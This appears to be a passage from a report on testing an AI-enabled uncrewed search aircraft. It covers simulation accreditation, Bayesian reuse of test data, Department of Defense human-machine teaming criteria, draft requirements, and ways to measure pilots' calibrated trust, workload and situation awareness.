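The team also investigated which conditions were worth counting. They trained 31 object-detection models on RarePlanes, a public collection of overhead images of aircraft, leaving one level of one condition out of each model's training data. Leaving out an image resolution, a type of landscape or an hour of the day significantly affected precision, recall and a score that combines the two. Leaving out a season significantly affected only recall. A randomly generated control label had no significant effect, which suggests that the method was not just finding patterns in noise.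 But the method requires too many models when testers want to study many conditions, or pairs of them.

The manual gives no minimum score for either measure, and there is not yet an obvious one in the research. Freeman and Kerr call the study of test adequacy for machine learning "nascent". Coverage also measures only the conditions that someone thought to record. If nobody recorded glare, a dataset could have complete coverage without any images of glare. The test agency should therefore agree on its list of conditions with pilots and intelligence staff before it sets a minimum, and explain its choice in the plan.

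### When simulated runs can count

Simulation can supply thousands of trials, including some too dangerous to fly. It can also mix live, virtual and constructive elements. For example, the real search aircraft could fly over an empty sea while software adds simulated boats to its sensor images and a pilot in a ground simulator accepts or rejects the aircraft's reports.

By law, simulation alone cannot serve as an operational test, but simulated results can replace some of the live data that a test needs. The rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) ("the simulation manual"), which gives three examples of suitable uses:

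- representing enemy weapons or targets when testers can't obtain real ones
- creating situations that live tests can't reproduce because of scale, safety or another defensible limit
- adding forces to the battle when enough real units aren't available

The examples don't include saving money, although a programme might argue that cost is a defensible limit. The working group should record its reason in the test strategy. Otherwise, simulated flights could gradually replace live ones that were merely inconvenient.

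Before anyone relies on the results, the operational test agency has to accredit the simulation, which means formally accepting it for a particular use. The process has five main steps:

1. The agency states the intended use and decides how much error it can accept.
2. The simulation's manager lists the results to compare with live data and the conditions in which to compare them.
3. The team predicts the results of live tests, runs those tests and uses the differences to improve the simulation.
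4. The manager reports the remaining uncertainty, and the agency decides whether the simulation is good enough.
5. The agency carries out the runs for record, which are the simulated trials that count as evidence.

If a programme is on the oversight list, the agency must finish accrediting the simulation before the runs for record unless the Director waives the rule. For these programmes, the operational test office also approves the simulation strategy and analyses the results itself. The search aircraft is not on the list, so its test agency will accredit the simulation and use the results without that outside review.

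The team may not validate a simulation with the same data used to build or train it. If engineers adjusted their simulated haze until it matched ten flights in May, they need data from other flights to show that the haze is realistic. For the same reason, testers withhold an independent dataset from a classifier's developer.

The Department of Defense also requires a statistical calculation, such as a power analysis, to show that there is enough live data. Suppose the simulated aircraft finds 95% of boats in haze, but the real one finds only 80%. If the testers fly 22 times with one boat each, and reject the simulation if the aircraft misses four or more, they have about a two-in-three chance of detecting the difference. A more reliable check would need more flights, so simulation reduces the need for live testing less than its marketing might suggest.

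### The limits of simulation

The simulation manual separates statistical error, which shrinks as testers add runs, from systematic error, which does not. In the haze example, 10,000 simulated flights would give an estimated success rate very close to 95%, with a narrow margin of error that would make the estimate look more certain, but the real aircraft would still find only 80% of boats.

Accreditation covers only the intended use and the conditions the team has checked. A simulator that represents lost radio links well might not be suitable for measuring how many boats the aircraft finds in haze. Where no live data exists, testers can compare the simulation with a more detailed one, vary its settings to see which affect the results, or ask experts to review it. They must report the lack of live data as a limitation, and in some cases it prevents accreditation for those conditions.

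The Department of Defense allows testers to extend live test results to untested conditions using physical laws or other well-established knowledge. Testers can estimate fuel consumption this way at an altitude between two tested ones, but no comparable law describes how a learned classifier will respond to an unfamiliar pattern of waves.

Simulated tests also need accurate models of enemy weapons. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its report for fiscal year 2025, warns that rival countries are developing weapons faster than the department can build validated, detailed models of them. The intelligence community had validated only two threat models for recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships. DOT&E wants the department to invest in a credible synthetic range for autonomous systems, where testers could connect real hardware and software to simulated surroundings.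 Until the range exists, the search aircraft's programme may have to build its own jamming model and find live data to check it.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* (2025), Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recalls a dogfighting program from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency that easily beat a human pilot in a simulation. An operational tester couldn't use that result to predict success in real combat without evidence that the simulation represented the aircraft, their sensors and the opponent well enough.

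### Reusing earlier results

Before an operational trial starts, a programme has often paid for many contractor and developmental flights. The AI test manual tells test agencies to use relevant data from those flights as much as possible. That data may be more useful if programmes follow the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which recommends continuous and adversarial testing during development.

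Freeman and Kerr propose Bayesian methods for combining results. Testers begin with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what they already believe about the success rate. They update it with new results to obtain a *posterior*, which can serve as the prior for the next round.

The amount of testing needed depends heavily on how much weight the testers give to old data. Suppose the search aircraft made 20 developmental flights without a failure, and before those flights the testers considered every success rate equally likely. They want to be 90% sure that the rate is above 90%. If each old flight counts as much as a new one, one successful operational flight is enough. If each old flight counts half as much, they need 11 operational flights without a failure, and if they ignore the old flights, they need 21.

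The right weight depends on how similar the flights were. Freeman and Kerr's team compared several Bayesian approaches using reliability data from the Stryker, an Army armoured vehicle. They found that combining the data helped, but the results were defensible only if the testers could justify their assumptions. A companion report, *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition* (Freeman and Kerr, 2025), also covers this work. Middle-tier acquisition is the rapid route that the search aircraft is on. The aircraft's testers should choose the weight before they see the operational results and report how a lower weight would change the conclusion.

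### Choosing each test from the last result

In sequential testing, testers use the results so far to choose the next trial. The university team tried this on the vision system of a simulated self-driving car. Its method used simulations of different realism and cost, and each test was chosen because it was expected to give the largest reduction per dollar in uncertainty about whether the system met its requirements. The team measured this uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when testers are sure either way and highest when they have no idea.

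| Way of choosing tests | Tests needed to reach the target | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential method | 17 | 1.61 |
| Most realistic simulation only | 10 | 4.34 |
| Random choice | 12 | 3.07 |

The sequential method needed the most tests but took an estimated 63% less computing effort than using only the most realistic simulation, because most of its tests required little computing. The estimates are based on factors such as the number of pixels and the layers of simulated weather. They don't include aircraft, crews or range time, and even the most realistic tests were simulations. Freeman and Kerr call the method promising and recommend trying it on a realistic acquisition.

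The method also relies on an estimate of how well each simulation represents the real system. If testers overestimate this for a cheap simulation, the method will select it too often, and the calculated uncertainty will fall even though the real uncertainty has not. Live flights at fixed points in the sequence would help expose this mistake.

A related approach, adaptive design, adds tests where results vary most or where predictions are worst. Freeman and Kerr recommend it for electronic warfare systems that learn, since a test facility may have only a few weeks and a couple of thousand runs for each system. They acknowledge that researchers still need to work out when to stop testing. If testers stop as soon as the results look good, they will overstate the system's performance. Extra tests in difficult conditions also lower the raw success rate, so testers have to adjust for how often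 those conditions occur on real missions.

### Updating the measures

Wallin also wrote CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), which recommends that programme offices work with testers and operators from early on and keep revising their performance measures. He argues that technical scores may not correspond directly to mission success. A new version of the search aircraft's classifier might have higher recall but send so many false reports that the pilot stops reading them.

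As a possible improvement, Freeman and Kerr's team explored giving classifiers partial credit for near misses. Calling a patrol boat a fishing boat would then score better than reporting empty sea. But the ranking of classifiers depended on the weights the researchers chose. Some weights favoured a cautious classifier that reported only "boat", and others favoured one that guessed the exact type. Pilots should help set the weights, since they know which mistake would do more harm.

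Changing measures late in a programme makes it easier to hide a poor result. If recall is disappointing, a manager can propose a measure on which the aircraft does better and describe the change as learning from experience. The working group can revise its measures during development, but should finalise them before the operational trial. If it has to change one afterwards, it should report the results on both the old measure and the new one.

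CNAS also recommends that the department give programmes and contractors common, validated simulation tools so they don't each have to build their own. This would save money and make results easier to compare, but an error in a shared model of haze would affect every programme that used it. Each test agency would still have to check that the model was suitable for the agency's intended use.

The report's proposal on range safety could make live flights cheaper. Wallin wants the department to adapt its safety rules to uncrewed systems, because losing one poses a different risk to human life than losing a crewed aircraft. The search aircraft could benefit when it flies alone over an empty range. Flights that test how it works with the crewed aircraft would still need the stricter rules, because a collision could kill the pilot.

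## Stating what is expected of a machine teammate

Flights with the crewed aircraft need the strictest safety rules. Before paying for these flights, the working group should write down what it expects the search aircraft and its pilot to do together. The AI test manual lists what to evaluate but gives no pass marks, so the programme has to set its own.

### The eight human-machine items

Paragraph 3.3.a(3) of the Department of Defense's AI test manual lists eight items under human-machine integration. Test agencies must evaluate these items, and may add others, to support their findings on effectiveness and suitability.

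| Item | What testers evaluate | Example from the search aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Tasks | What the system, including the human, should do, how it should do it and what might prevent it | The aircraft scans and the pilot judges each contact, but haze may hide boats from both |
| (b) Usability | How easy the system and its interfaces are to use | The pilot can reject a report without taking a hand off the controls |
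| (c) Accuracy, response time and workload | How often the system does its tasks correctly, how often it does unintended ones, how fast it responds and how much work it can handle | The aircraft finds most boats, stays in its area and can follow several contacts at once |
| (d) Prediction and interpretation | How well the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected range of performance | The pilot knows that the aircraft will circle back to a faint contact, and what it tends to do in fog |
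| (e) Confidence | Whether confidence exists between the user and the system, and whether the user can interpret its decisions | The pilot can tell why the aircraft reported a contact |
| (f) Unexpected behaviour | Whether the user can recognise it and react before it harms the mission | The pilot sees the aircraft searching the wrong bay and redirects it |
| (g) Instructions and resources | Whether users have what they need to operate, maintain and support the system | The handbook explains what a low-confidence report means |
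| (h) Teaming | Whether the human-machine teaming is effective and suitable | The pair finds boats reliably, and an ordinary squadron can keep it working |

The workload entry covers how much work the system can handle. Human factors specialists normally use the word for the load on a person, and elsewhere in the manual the department calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. A sensible plan would measure both, recording how many contacts the aircraft can follow at once and how many reports a minute the pilot can judge properly.

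The confidence entry is weaker than it looks because it concerns the "existence" of confidence, and a pilot who accepts every report, including the false ones, would meet that standard. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook for developmental testers has a better standard, calibrated trust, which means that a person relies on the system as much as its performance justifies. A pilot with calibrated trust in the search aircraft would rely on it heavily in clear air and much less in haze.

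A system is hardest to predict when conditions move outside the range in which there is good reason to expect it to work. In thick haze, a classifier can keep giving confident answers that are no longer reliable, and the pilot may have to work that out from other signs.

Together, the eight items mean that people should be able to predict and interpret what the machine does, even outside its normal limits, and should notice unexpected behaviour in time to correct it.

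### The human as part of the system

In the item on tasks, the department refers to "the DoD system (including the human)". An operator's mistake therefore counts against the system, as it does under the weapons autonomy directive, and a developer can't excuse a bad result by blaming the operator.

The department nevertheless expects the user to do most of the work of predicting, interpreting, recognising and reacting, with help from the interface and instructions. Only the item on accuracy, response time and workload is mainly about what the machine does. No item covers whether the machine detects that the pilot is overloaded or announces a change of plan before making it.

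A good designer will build in some warning of the machine's next move even without a requirement to, since pilots struggle to predict a machine that gives none. But a programme can also improve users' scores through training alone. Suppose the aircraft drifts north whenever it loses sight of the coast. Pilots who learn this in training can predict and correct the drift, so the results on prediction and unexpected behaviour may look good even though every pilot must watch for a fault the developer could have fixed. The programme therefore needs to state what the aircraft must do as well as what the pilot must be able to do.

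### What researchers expect of a teammate

Researchers who study human-machine teams usually expect more of the machine. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's review, defines a team as a group whose members depend on one another, have their own roles and work toward a common goal. A rifle or a map is not a team member, even if a soldier relies heavily on it, because it has no role that adjusts to the soldier's. The search aircraft comes closer if it changes where it looks next based on which reports the pilot accepts.

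The committee expected such teams to outperform people or machines working alone only if the people could understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions using its input, and control it in time. The manual has items that closely match predicting and controlling the system and one that loosely matches trust, but it has no separate item for the accuracy of the user's decisions. Testers can cover this under accuracy if they treat the pilot as part of the system and score the pilot's final choice as well as the classifier's report.

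Shared goals are the least settled part of the research. The National Academies acknowledged that the meaning of goal alignment was unclear, and suggested that teammates might have different goals as long as these don't conflict. But goals can conflict without anyone intending it. If a developer tunes the classifier to miss as few boats as possible, it will produce many doubtful reports, while the pilot needs few interruptions. Both people want to find boats, but the more the aircraft reports, the less attention the pilot can give to each contact.

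Communication is easier to define. The committee cites work at NASA that calls for people and automation to exchange information about their goals and reasons, and for the automation to show what it is doing and why. The explanation has to come in time to be useful. An engineer who queries a model after a flight may learn a lot about it, but the committee considered this in no way equivalent to a teammate's understanding under time pressure. A pilot with ten seconds to judge a report might be better served by a cropped image of the contact than by a full explanation of the model's reasoning.

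The ability to exchange messages also doesn't make a machine a good teammate. In one experiment that the committee describes, a software agent joined people in a three-member team controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. The agent could communicate in a restricted form of English but didn't anticipate what its teammates needed to know. Having to ask for information delayed their work on targets. They also picked up the agent's habits, and coordination broke down across the whole team. A test of the agent's messages alone could have missed this. In the same line of research, however, an agent designed to model good coordination improved the way its team worked.

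Researchers also expect a machine teammate to adapt to its partner, which conflicts with the department's narrower expectation. If the search aircraft holds back doubtful reports when the pilot is busy, the pilot gets fewer interruptions but can no longer be sure whether a quiet spell means the aircraft has found nothing or is withholding reports. An aircraft that behaves the same way every time is a less capable partner but easier to predict. The department's expectation is probably the safer starting point, and an aircraft designed to adapt should show the pilot when it is doing so.

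Control may also pass back and forth during a mission. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a person and an AI-managed sensor watching a large area. Testers need to know whether the two share the area or split it, whether the split can change, and which of them decides. The AI test manual has no separate item for such handovers. According to a NATO working group cited by the National Academies, people need five things to have meaningful control: the freedom to choose, the ability to change what the system does, enough time to do it, an understanding of the situation, and an understanding of how the system will behave. A pilot who receives control two seconds before a collision is free to choose and able to change what the aircraft does, but doesn't have enough time.

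### How far the research can guide a programme

The committee found in 2022 that AI systems fell well short of being effective teammates. That judgement predates the spread of today's language models, so it is a poor guide to how well a machine can now hold a conversation. The gaps the committee found in the evidence take longer to close. It said that no model of human-AI teams could yet quantify the relative importance of different team characteristics, and that most research had studied teams that worked together for only hours, often in one place.

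*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey with co-authors from the Army Research Laboratory, describes an earlier review of 76 studies, which found that most took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to the real world. The survey also lists ten related terms with overlapping definitions, from human-machine interaction to human-autonomy teaming.

In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers in full and found that the word "team" covered very different arrangements. Of 27 papers about one person working with an AI, 14 used the language of teams or collaboration, as did 20 of 23 about groups of peers. Only 20 of the 86 specified who could see the AI's output. Shi, Wang and colleagues chose the papers to bring out such differences, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. Still, a finding about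 a hospital team that coordinates around an AI may not apply to a lone pilot who receives reports that nobody else can see.

The Department of Defense's guidebook defines human-machine teaming as work with an AI-enabled system that goes beyond the established ways of using a machine as a tool, and describes the measures for it as still evolving. A programme can take ideas from the research about what to look for, but it will rarely find an existing threshold for passing.

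### Teammate or tool

Some researchers would rather drop the word "teammate". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves people's goals and that people stay in control. He asks whether users who expect a perfect teammate will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human-AI collaboration, explains the objection that calling a machine a teammate suggests it shares agency with people, which makes it less clear who is responsible. The term may also encourage people to trust the machine too much, or to reject it after it disappoints them.

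The National Academies quote one definition of "teammate-likeness" that depends on how far a person sees the machine as altruistic and benevolent. A pilot who thought of a search aircraft this way would be mistaken about a program that sorts images, and might forgive errors that ought to prompt a closer look.

The committee granted that these arguments had merit but kept the word. In its view, calling a machine a teammate doesn't make it a person's equal or give it authority, and people should remain in charge for ethical and practical reasons. It also opposed giving AI systems human-like features, since these mislead users. The armed forces already work with dogs and sea mammals, so team members need not be human. The word draws attention to how the members depend on each other, which the committee argued matters more as machines become more capable.

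This is a good answer to the claim that a team must blur responsibility, because responsibility depends on what commanders and designers specify. It is a weaker answer to the worry about trust, because pilots will respond to what "teammate" means to them, whatever definition the committee prefers. A programme could test whether the word matters by describing the same simulated aircraft to one group of pilots as a teammate and to another as a search tool, then comparing how many false reports each group accepts. The six pilots in the draft test strategy would be too few to show anything but a very large effect.

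Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, offers a middle position, in which people act as "handlers" of autonomous systems, much as they do with working dogs. A handler learns what the animal does well, expects it to be unpredictable at times and remains responsible for the outcome. Wood also draws on work that separates trust that a system is capable and reliable (performance trust) from trust that it is sincere and ethical (moral trust). A drone might hit vehicles very reliably while taking no account of civilians nearby. The same drone might suit a unit at war but not a peacekeeping force, so whether people should trust it depends partly on the mission.

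The comparison with dogs captures the need for practice and for a clearly responsible person. It fails when software changes, because a retrained classifier may behave differently overnight in every aircraft that receives it, while a handler's knowledge of a dog stays useful from one week to the next. Wood accepts that the analogy is imperfect and treats it as a starting point. However, he thinks people should eventually see these systems as collaborators, which Shneiderman warns against.

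The dispute affects what testers should tell pilots more than what they should measure. Both sides want people in charge and machines that behave predictably. Testers should design trials that test the pilot and aircraft as a team, because testing them separately would hide coordination failures like those in the remotely piloted aircraft experiment. But the training course can describe what the aircraft does and where it fails without calling it a teammate.

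### From a vague expectation to a requirement

Programmes often begin with statements such as "the aircraft supports the pilot" or "the aircraft finds boats as well as a human observer". The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that comparisons like the second are ambiguous, even though they look more precise. They could refer to average or peak performance, and to the best human or an ordinary one. Suppose three observers find 90%, 80% and 55% of boats, an average of 75%, and the aircraft finds 78%. The aircraft does better than the observers' average but worse than two of the three. Programmes need to specify in the requirement which comparison counts, and that the aircraft and the observers must search the same water in the same conditions.

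The statement "The aircraft supports the pilot" needs to be broken down. The guidebook advises testers to look at what the machine communicates, when and how, which is a good way to do this. The figures below are invented, and a real programme would set its own based on its mission.

| Part of the expectation | Draft requirement |
|---|---|
| What the aircraft reports | Each report gives the contact's position, type, time and image, with high, medium or low confidence. Only the pilot receives it. |
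| When it reports | In clear air, the pilot receives a report on at least 90% of boats within 20 seconds of their coming into sensor range. |
| How far to rely on it | At least 90% of high-confidence reports are real boats, in clear air and in haze separately. |
| Outside its limits | When haze makes the images too poor to use, the display marks the area as unsearched within 15 seconds. |
| Handing over control | When the pilot assigns a new area, the aircraft confirms within 5 seconds, and the display shows what it left unfinished. |
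| When the link fails | The display shows the failure within 5 seconds. The aircraft keeps to its own height band, stores its contacts and flies home after 10 minutes without a link. |
| What the pilot can do | After the standard course, pilots who are also handling normal radio traffic notice a search of the wrong area and correct it within 60 seconds, in at least 90% of trials. |

Starting the clock when the boat comes into sensor range means the measured time includes how long the classifier takes to identify it. If the clock started at identification, a classifier could take two minutes to identify a boat and still meet the 20-second limit. Testers can start the clock at sensor range because they know where they put the boats.

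Much of the table concerns times when the display shows no contacts. This could mean that the sea is empty, that the aircraft can't see through the haze or that the link has failed, and the pilot should respond differently in each case. The need to distinguish these cases doesn't follow from "supports the pilot", and a developer who read only that phrase might reasonably build a display that shows only contacts.

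The percentages, like the number of flights, need a standard of proof. If 54 of 60 high-confidence reports are real boats, the score is 90%, but showing with 90% confidence that the true rate is at least 90% would allow only two false reports in 60. The programme should state which standard it means, or the developer and the testers may both claim to be right.

Two measures proposed by the National Academies can help set the limits. One is the time the AI needs to resolve an uncertainty divided by the time available for the decision, and the committee wanted this ratio to be well below one. If the aircraft takes 40 seconds to decide whether a shape is a boat, and the pilot has 50 seconds before passing the turning point, the ratio is 0.8 and the pilot has only 10 seconds left to judge the report. Cutting the aircraft's time to 10 seconds would lower the ratio to 0.2.

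The other measure is the over-promise rate, the share of relevant situations in which the system falls short of what people were led to expect. If the aircraft is supposed to warn of poor visibility but fails to in 5 of 50 hazy periods, its rate for that promise is 10%. The committee points out that a programme can lower the rate by improving the system or by promising less. Promising less is sometimes the honest choice, but if the programme promised nothing in haze, the aircraft would have a perfect score and be of no use to a squadron on a hazy coast. The requirement therefore has to set a minimum level of performance as well as a maximum over-promise rate.

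Separate requirements for the aircraft and the pilot also make a failure easier to fix. Suppose the aircraft searches the wrong area and the pilot fails to correct it. If the display showed the aircraft's true position throughout, the programme might look at the pilot's training or workload, but more training would do little good if the display was a minute out of date.

The pilot's requirement is the easiest to test too gently. Testers should use typical pilots and, as the guidebook advises, check that they can monitor the system when overloaded, tired or bored. Boredom is a risk on a search because a pilot may see nothing but water for three hours before the aircraft strays. At least some trials should therefore begin late in a long, uneventful flight.

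## Measuring the human and the machine together

Once pilots start flying with the search aircraft, testers can check most of the draft requirements with a clock and a record of where they put the boats. It is harder to tell whether the pilots rely on the aircraft as much as they should, because two crews can finish a trial with the same score even when one is far worse at judging the aircraft's reports.

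### Two crews with the same score

Suppose each crew receives the same 200 reports, 160 right and 40 wrong. A decision is correct if the crew accepts a right report or rejects a wrong one.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Right reports accepted | 150 of 160 (94%) | 130 of 160 (81%) |
| Wrong reports accepted | 24 of 40 (60%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Correct decisions | 166 of 200 (83%) | 166 of 200 (83%) |

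The crews tie only because the aircraft is right 80% of the time. If *p* is the share of reports that are right, and each crew keeps its habits, their expected scores are:

Crew A: 0.9375*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*)

Crew B: 0.8125*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*)

In haze, where perhaps half the reports are right, crew A falls to about 67% and crew B rises to about 86%. In very clear air, with 95% of reports right, crew A would score 91% and crew B 82%. Crew A could therefore score higher in a trial flown only in good weather, even though it would do much worse than crew B in haze.

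The score also weights all mistakes equally. Crew A misses 10 real boats and chases 24 false contacts, while crew B misses 30 boats and chases 4 false contacts. If missing a boat is worse than a wasted trip, as it would be in a rescue, crew A does better as long as the aircraft stays at 80%.

Testers can use signal detection theory to separate a crew's willingness to accept reports from its ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. The usual measure of that ability, *d*′, is the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong reports after converting each rate to a position on a normal curve. It is about 1.3 for crew A and 2.2 for crew B. Crew B is more cautious and also better at telling right reports from wrong ones.

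Calibration concerns how a crew's reliance changes when the aircraft becomes more or less dependable, so testers still need results from at least two conditions to judge whether either crew's trust is calibrated. If crew A were well calibrated, it would become more suspicious in haze, and the forecast of 67% would be too pessimistic. Testers also can't judge calibration by comparing the share of reports a crew accepts with the share that are right. If 80% of the aircraft's reports were right, a crew that accepted 80% of them at random would match that rate but make only 68% of its decisions correctly.

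The Department of Defense's AI test manual sets a lower standard, the "existence of confidence" between user and system. Crew A accepts 87% of all reports and crew B accepts 67%, so crew A would probably meet this standard more easily. The manual also has an item on recognising unexpected behaviour, and crew B would do better on it if testers count a false report as unexpected behaviour.

Operators' excessive trust in a weapon system has killed people. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, describe how the Patriot air defence system intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three aircrew. In their account, the operators had the time and means to check the tracks and stop both engagements. They didn't because their training had taught them to trust the system rather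 than question unusual information, a problem that the system's record against missiles did not reveal.

Razin works at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) and Alexander at the operational test office. They argue that testers should aim for calibrated trust rather than maximum trust, and point out that vendors have an interest in maximizing it.

### Trust questionnaires

The simplest way to find out whether pilots trust the aircraft is to ask them. The best-known questionnaire is the Trust in Automated Systems Survey, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate how much they agree with statements that express trust in a system or suspicion of it.

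*Positive Bias in the Trust in Automated Systems Survey* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original version skews answers toward positive ratings. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of scales for research on robots, criticise how Jian and her colleagues built the survey (*Trust in Automation*, 2025). Jian's team tested single words, but the final survey consists of statements, and the team did not report how it turned the words into statements or whether anyone had tested the statements. A programme that set a pass mark of five out of seven on this survey would have little idea what the mark meant. It could more safely use the survey to compare two displays, since the skew should affect both in roughly the same way.

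Razin and Alexander count more than 60 trust surveys. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023), a meta-analysis of these surveys, describes their validation as highly variable.

IDA developed its own scale, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which has nine statements that users rate from 1 to 7. Four cover users' understanding of the system, such as whether they know its limitations. The other five cover its performance, such as whether it behaves consistently and whether its responses rarely surprise them. In the first validation, Wojton, Porter and colleagues tested the scale on separate military-affiliated and civilian samples. In both, the answers fell into the two expected groups and predicted scores on related psychological measures. This is useful evidence that the questions belong together and measure something like trust, but agreement between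 questionnaires does not show that either predicts what people will do.

In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, an April 2022 summary of a presentation, Porter and Fealing nevertheless recommended the scale for any human using any system, including for predicting when operators will misuse a system or fail to use it. In July, they published an experiment to test this. They recruited people through an online job site and analysed the results of 294. Participants sorted pictures of bullets from pictures of empty casings, with help from a simulated AI called Helper.

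Porter and Fealing randomly gave each participant a version of Helper that was right either 90% or 60% of the time, along with either an explanation of how it worked or an uninformative text of similar length. At first, participants could accept or override each of Helper's decisions. Later, they had to choose between Helper and manual sorting for four pictures at a time, with penalties of 1 to 100 points per error. They filled in the questionnaire three times.

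The trust scores partly followed Helper's accuracy. After the first round, they fell among people with the 60% version and did not change significantly among those with the 90% version. After the second round, they fell in both groups, even though Helper was as accurate as before. People may have disliked being unable to overrule single decisions, or the larger penalties may have worried them. A drop in trust scores during a trial therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the machine has got worse.

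The final scores did not predict reliance. Their correlation with the experiment's measure of reliance was −0.03, and a study of this size would very probably have detected a correlation as weak as 0.2. But that measure captured only how strongly people switched to manual sorting as penalties rose, and the average share who sorted manually varied only between 56% and 69%, so the scores had little change in behaviour to predict. The participants were also working at home for a dollar or two. The experiment is a good reason not to forecast reliance from the scale alone, though a trial with squadron pilots and real consequences might find a stronger link.

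The understanding questions are also weak because they record only whether users believe they understand the system. A pilot who wrongly thinks the aircraft detects boats well in haze could give the top rating to the statement about knowing its limitations. Testers can catch this by adding a short quiz with known answers, such as asking pilots to estimate how many of the aircraft's last 20 reports in haze were real boats.

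Razin and Alexander recommend short surveys during a task, especially if testers repeat them, and longer ones before or after it. They warn that too many questions tire people and make their answers worse. A pilot on a three-hour search could give one rating after searching each area and complete all nine items after landing.

### Workload and usability scales

Workload affects trust and reliance differently. In an experiment by Pearson (2016), 126 people chose the safest route for a military convoy after an automated tool and a human gave them conflicting advice. Their trust in the tool fell as their workload rose. But Razin and Alexander warn that an operator with too much information to process may have to rely on a system because there is no time to do anything else. A busy pilot might therefore trust the search aircraft less while accepting more of its reports. A tester who had only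 the questionnaire would wrongly conclude that the pilot was relying on the aircraft less.

The usual workload scale is the NASA Task Load Index. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, as well as their own performance, each from 0 to 100. Testers should report the six ratings separately, because an average can hide an important problem. A pilot who rates time pressure at 90 and everything else at 18 has an average of 30, which looks comfortable. Testers should also ask for the ratings soon after the busy period, because a pilot who fills in the form after a quiet flight home may have forgotten how hectic the search was.

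A low rating can also be a warning. Crew A might find the work easy because it accepts most reports without looking at them closely. Testers can check this by giving the pilots a second task, such as answering routine radio calls, and timing their responses. If crew A answers quickly and accepts many false reports, it had attention to spare and didn't use it on the images. If it answers slowly, the pilots may be overloaded.

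Usability scales measure how easy people find a system to use. The System Usability Scale has ten statements, alternately positive and negative, and converts the answers to a score from 0 to 100, with an average of about 68. The score is not a percentage. The scale can help identify confusing menus and awkward controls with little effort, but a display that is easy to use may still encourage poor decisions. If the search aircraft's display had one large button for accepting a report and hid the image behind two menus, pilots might rate it highly but accept more false reports than they would with a slower design.

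### Situation awareness probes

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening. Researchers usually divide it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. Testers can ask about each. For the search aircraft, they might ask the pilot where the aircraft is, which part of the bay it has not searched, and where it will go next.

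Testers can check the answers to these questions against the aircraft's recorded position and plan. This makes the questions more useful than asking pilots to rate their own awareness, since a pilot who has missed something usually doesn't know it. They are also relevant to the department's interest in whether users can predict and interpret the system.

In the best-known method, testers freeze a simulation at an unexpected moment, blank the displays and ask the pilot questions. This works well in a simulator but not in flight. The freeze also interrupts the task, and pilots who have gone through it a few times may start memorising positions in case someone asks. Testers can instead ask one question at a time over the radio while the flight continues, and record the answer and how long it takes. A slow, correct answer may mean the pilot had to look it up, though a very slow one may only mean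 the pilot was busy.

Awareness does not guarantee a good decision. Crew A may know exactly where the aircraft is and still accept a picture of a whitecap as one of a boat. Testers should therefore ask some questions just before planted errors, to see whether the pilots who missed an error had also lost track of the aircraft.

### Physiological measures

Sensors on the pilot can collect data throughout a flight without interrupting it. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier review that covered heart-rate variability and brain activity as measures of trust.

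Physiological signals are hard to interpret. A pilot's heart rate may rise because a report looks wrong, the aircraft is turning hard or the cockpit is hot. Movement can also disturb the sensors. Comparing each pilot's readings with a resting baseline helps account for differences between people, but doesn't separate suspicion from effort during the flight. Razin and Alexander describe measuring trust from physiology as an active area of research that still needs support.

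A programme could reasonably use these signals to find moments worth examining. If a pilot's heart rate jumps before an unexplained rejection, testers can replay the recording and ask what the pilot noticed. The evidence is too weak to support a requirement such as keeping the pilot's heart rate below a given figure.

### Observed reliance

Pilots' actions provide the most direct evidence. The aircraft and the display can record each acceptance and rejection, how long the pilot took, whether they opened the image, and when they redirected the aircraft. Testers who know where the boats and decoys are can use these records to calculate the acceptance rates that distinguished crews A and B.

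Behaviour can have several causes, though. Porter and Fealing point out that someone may rely on a machine out of boredom, or because a task is too strenuous to do alone. Razin and Alexander cite experiments in which people followed a robot during simulated emergencies even after seeing it make serious mistakes. If the researchers had asked those people only what they did, they might have concluded that the people trusted the robot.

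Razin and Alexander therefore recommend combining surveys with behavioural and physiological measures. For the search aircraft, different combinations of results would call for different fixes. A pilot who accepts false reports and rates the aircraft highly may need better training on its limits. A pilot who accepts false reports but rates the aircraft poorly may be short of time or unable to see the image clearly. A third might reject many correct reports despite rating the aircraft highly, perhaps because the squadron punishes wasted trips more severely than missed boats.

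Pilots also rely on the aircraft when it reports nothing. A pilot who sees an empty display and stops looking out of the window has accepted that the area is clear, but hasn't pressed a button that would show this. Testers can measure this reliance only by including boats that the aircraft misses but the pilot could reasonably find, then recording where the pilot looks or steers.

### The department's frameworks

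Human systems integration means fitting a system to the people who use it, including their training, workload and safety. One of the four testing frameworks from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) covers it. The CDAO briefing *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) defines this testing as evaluating how well an AI capability helps people "observe and orient to their environment, make informed decisions, and carry out their missions".

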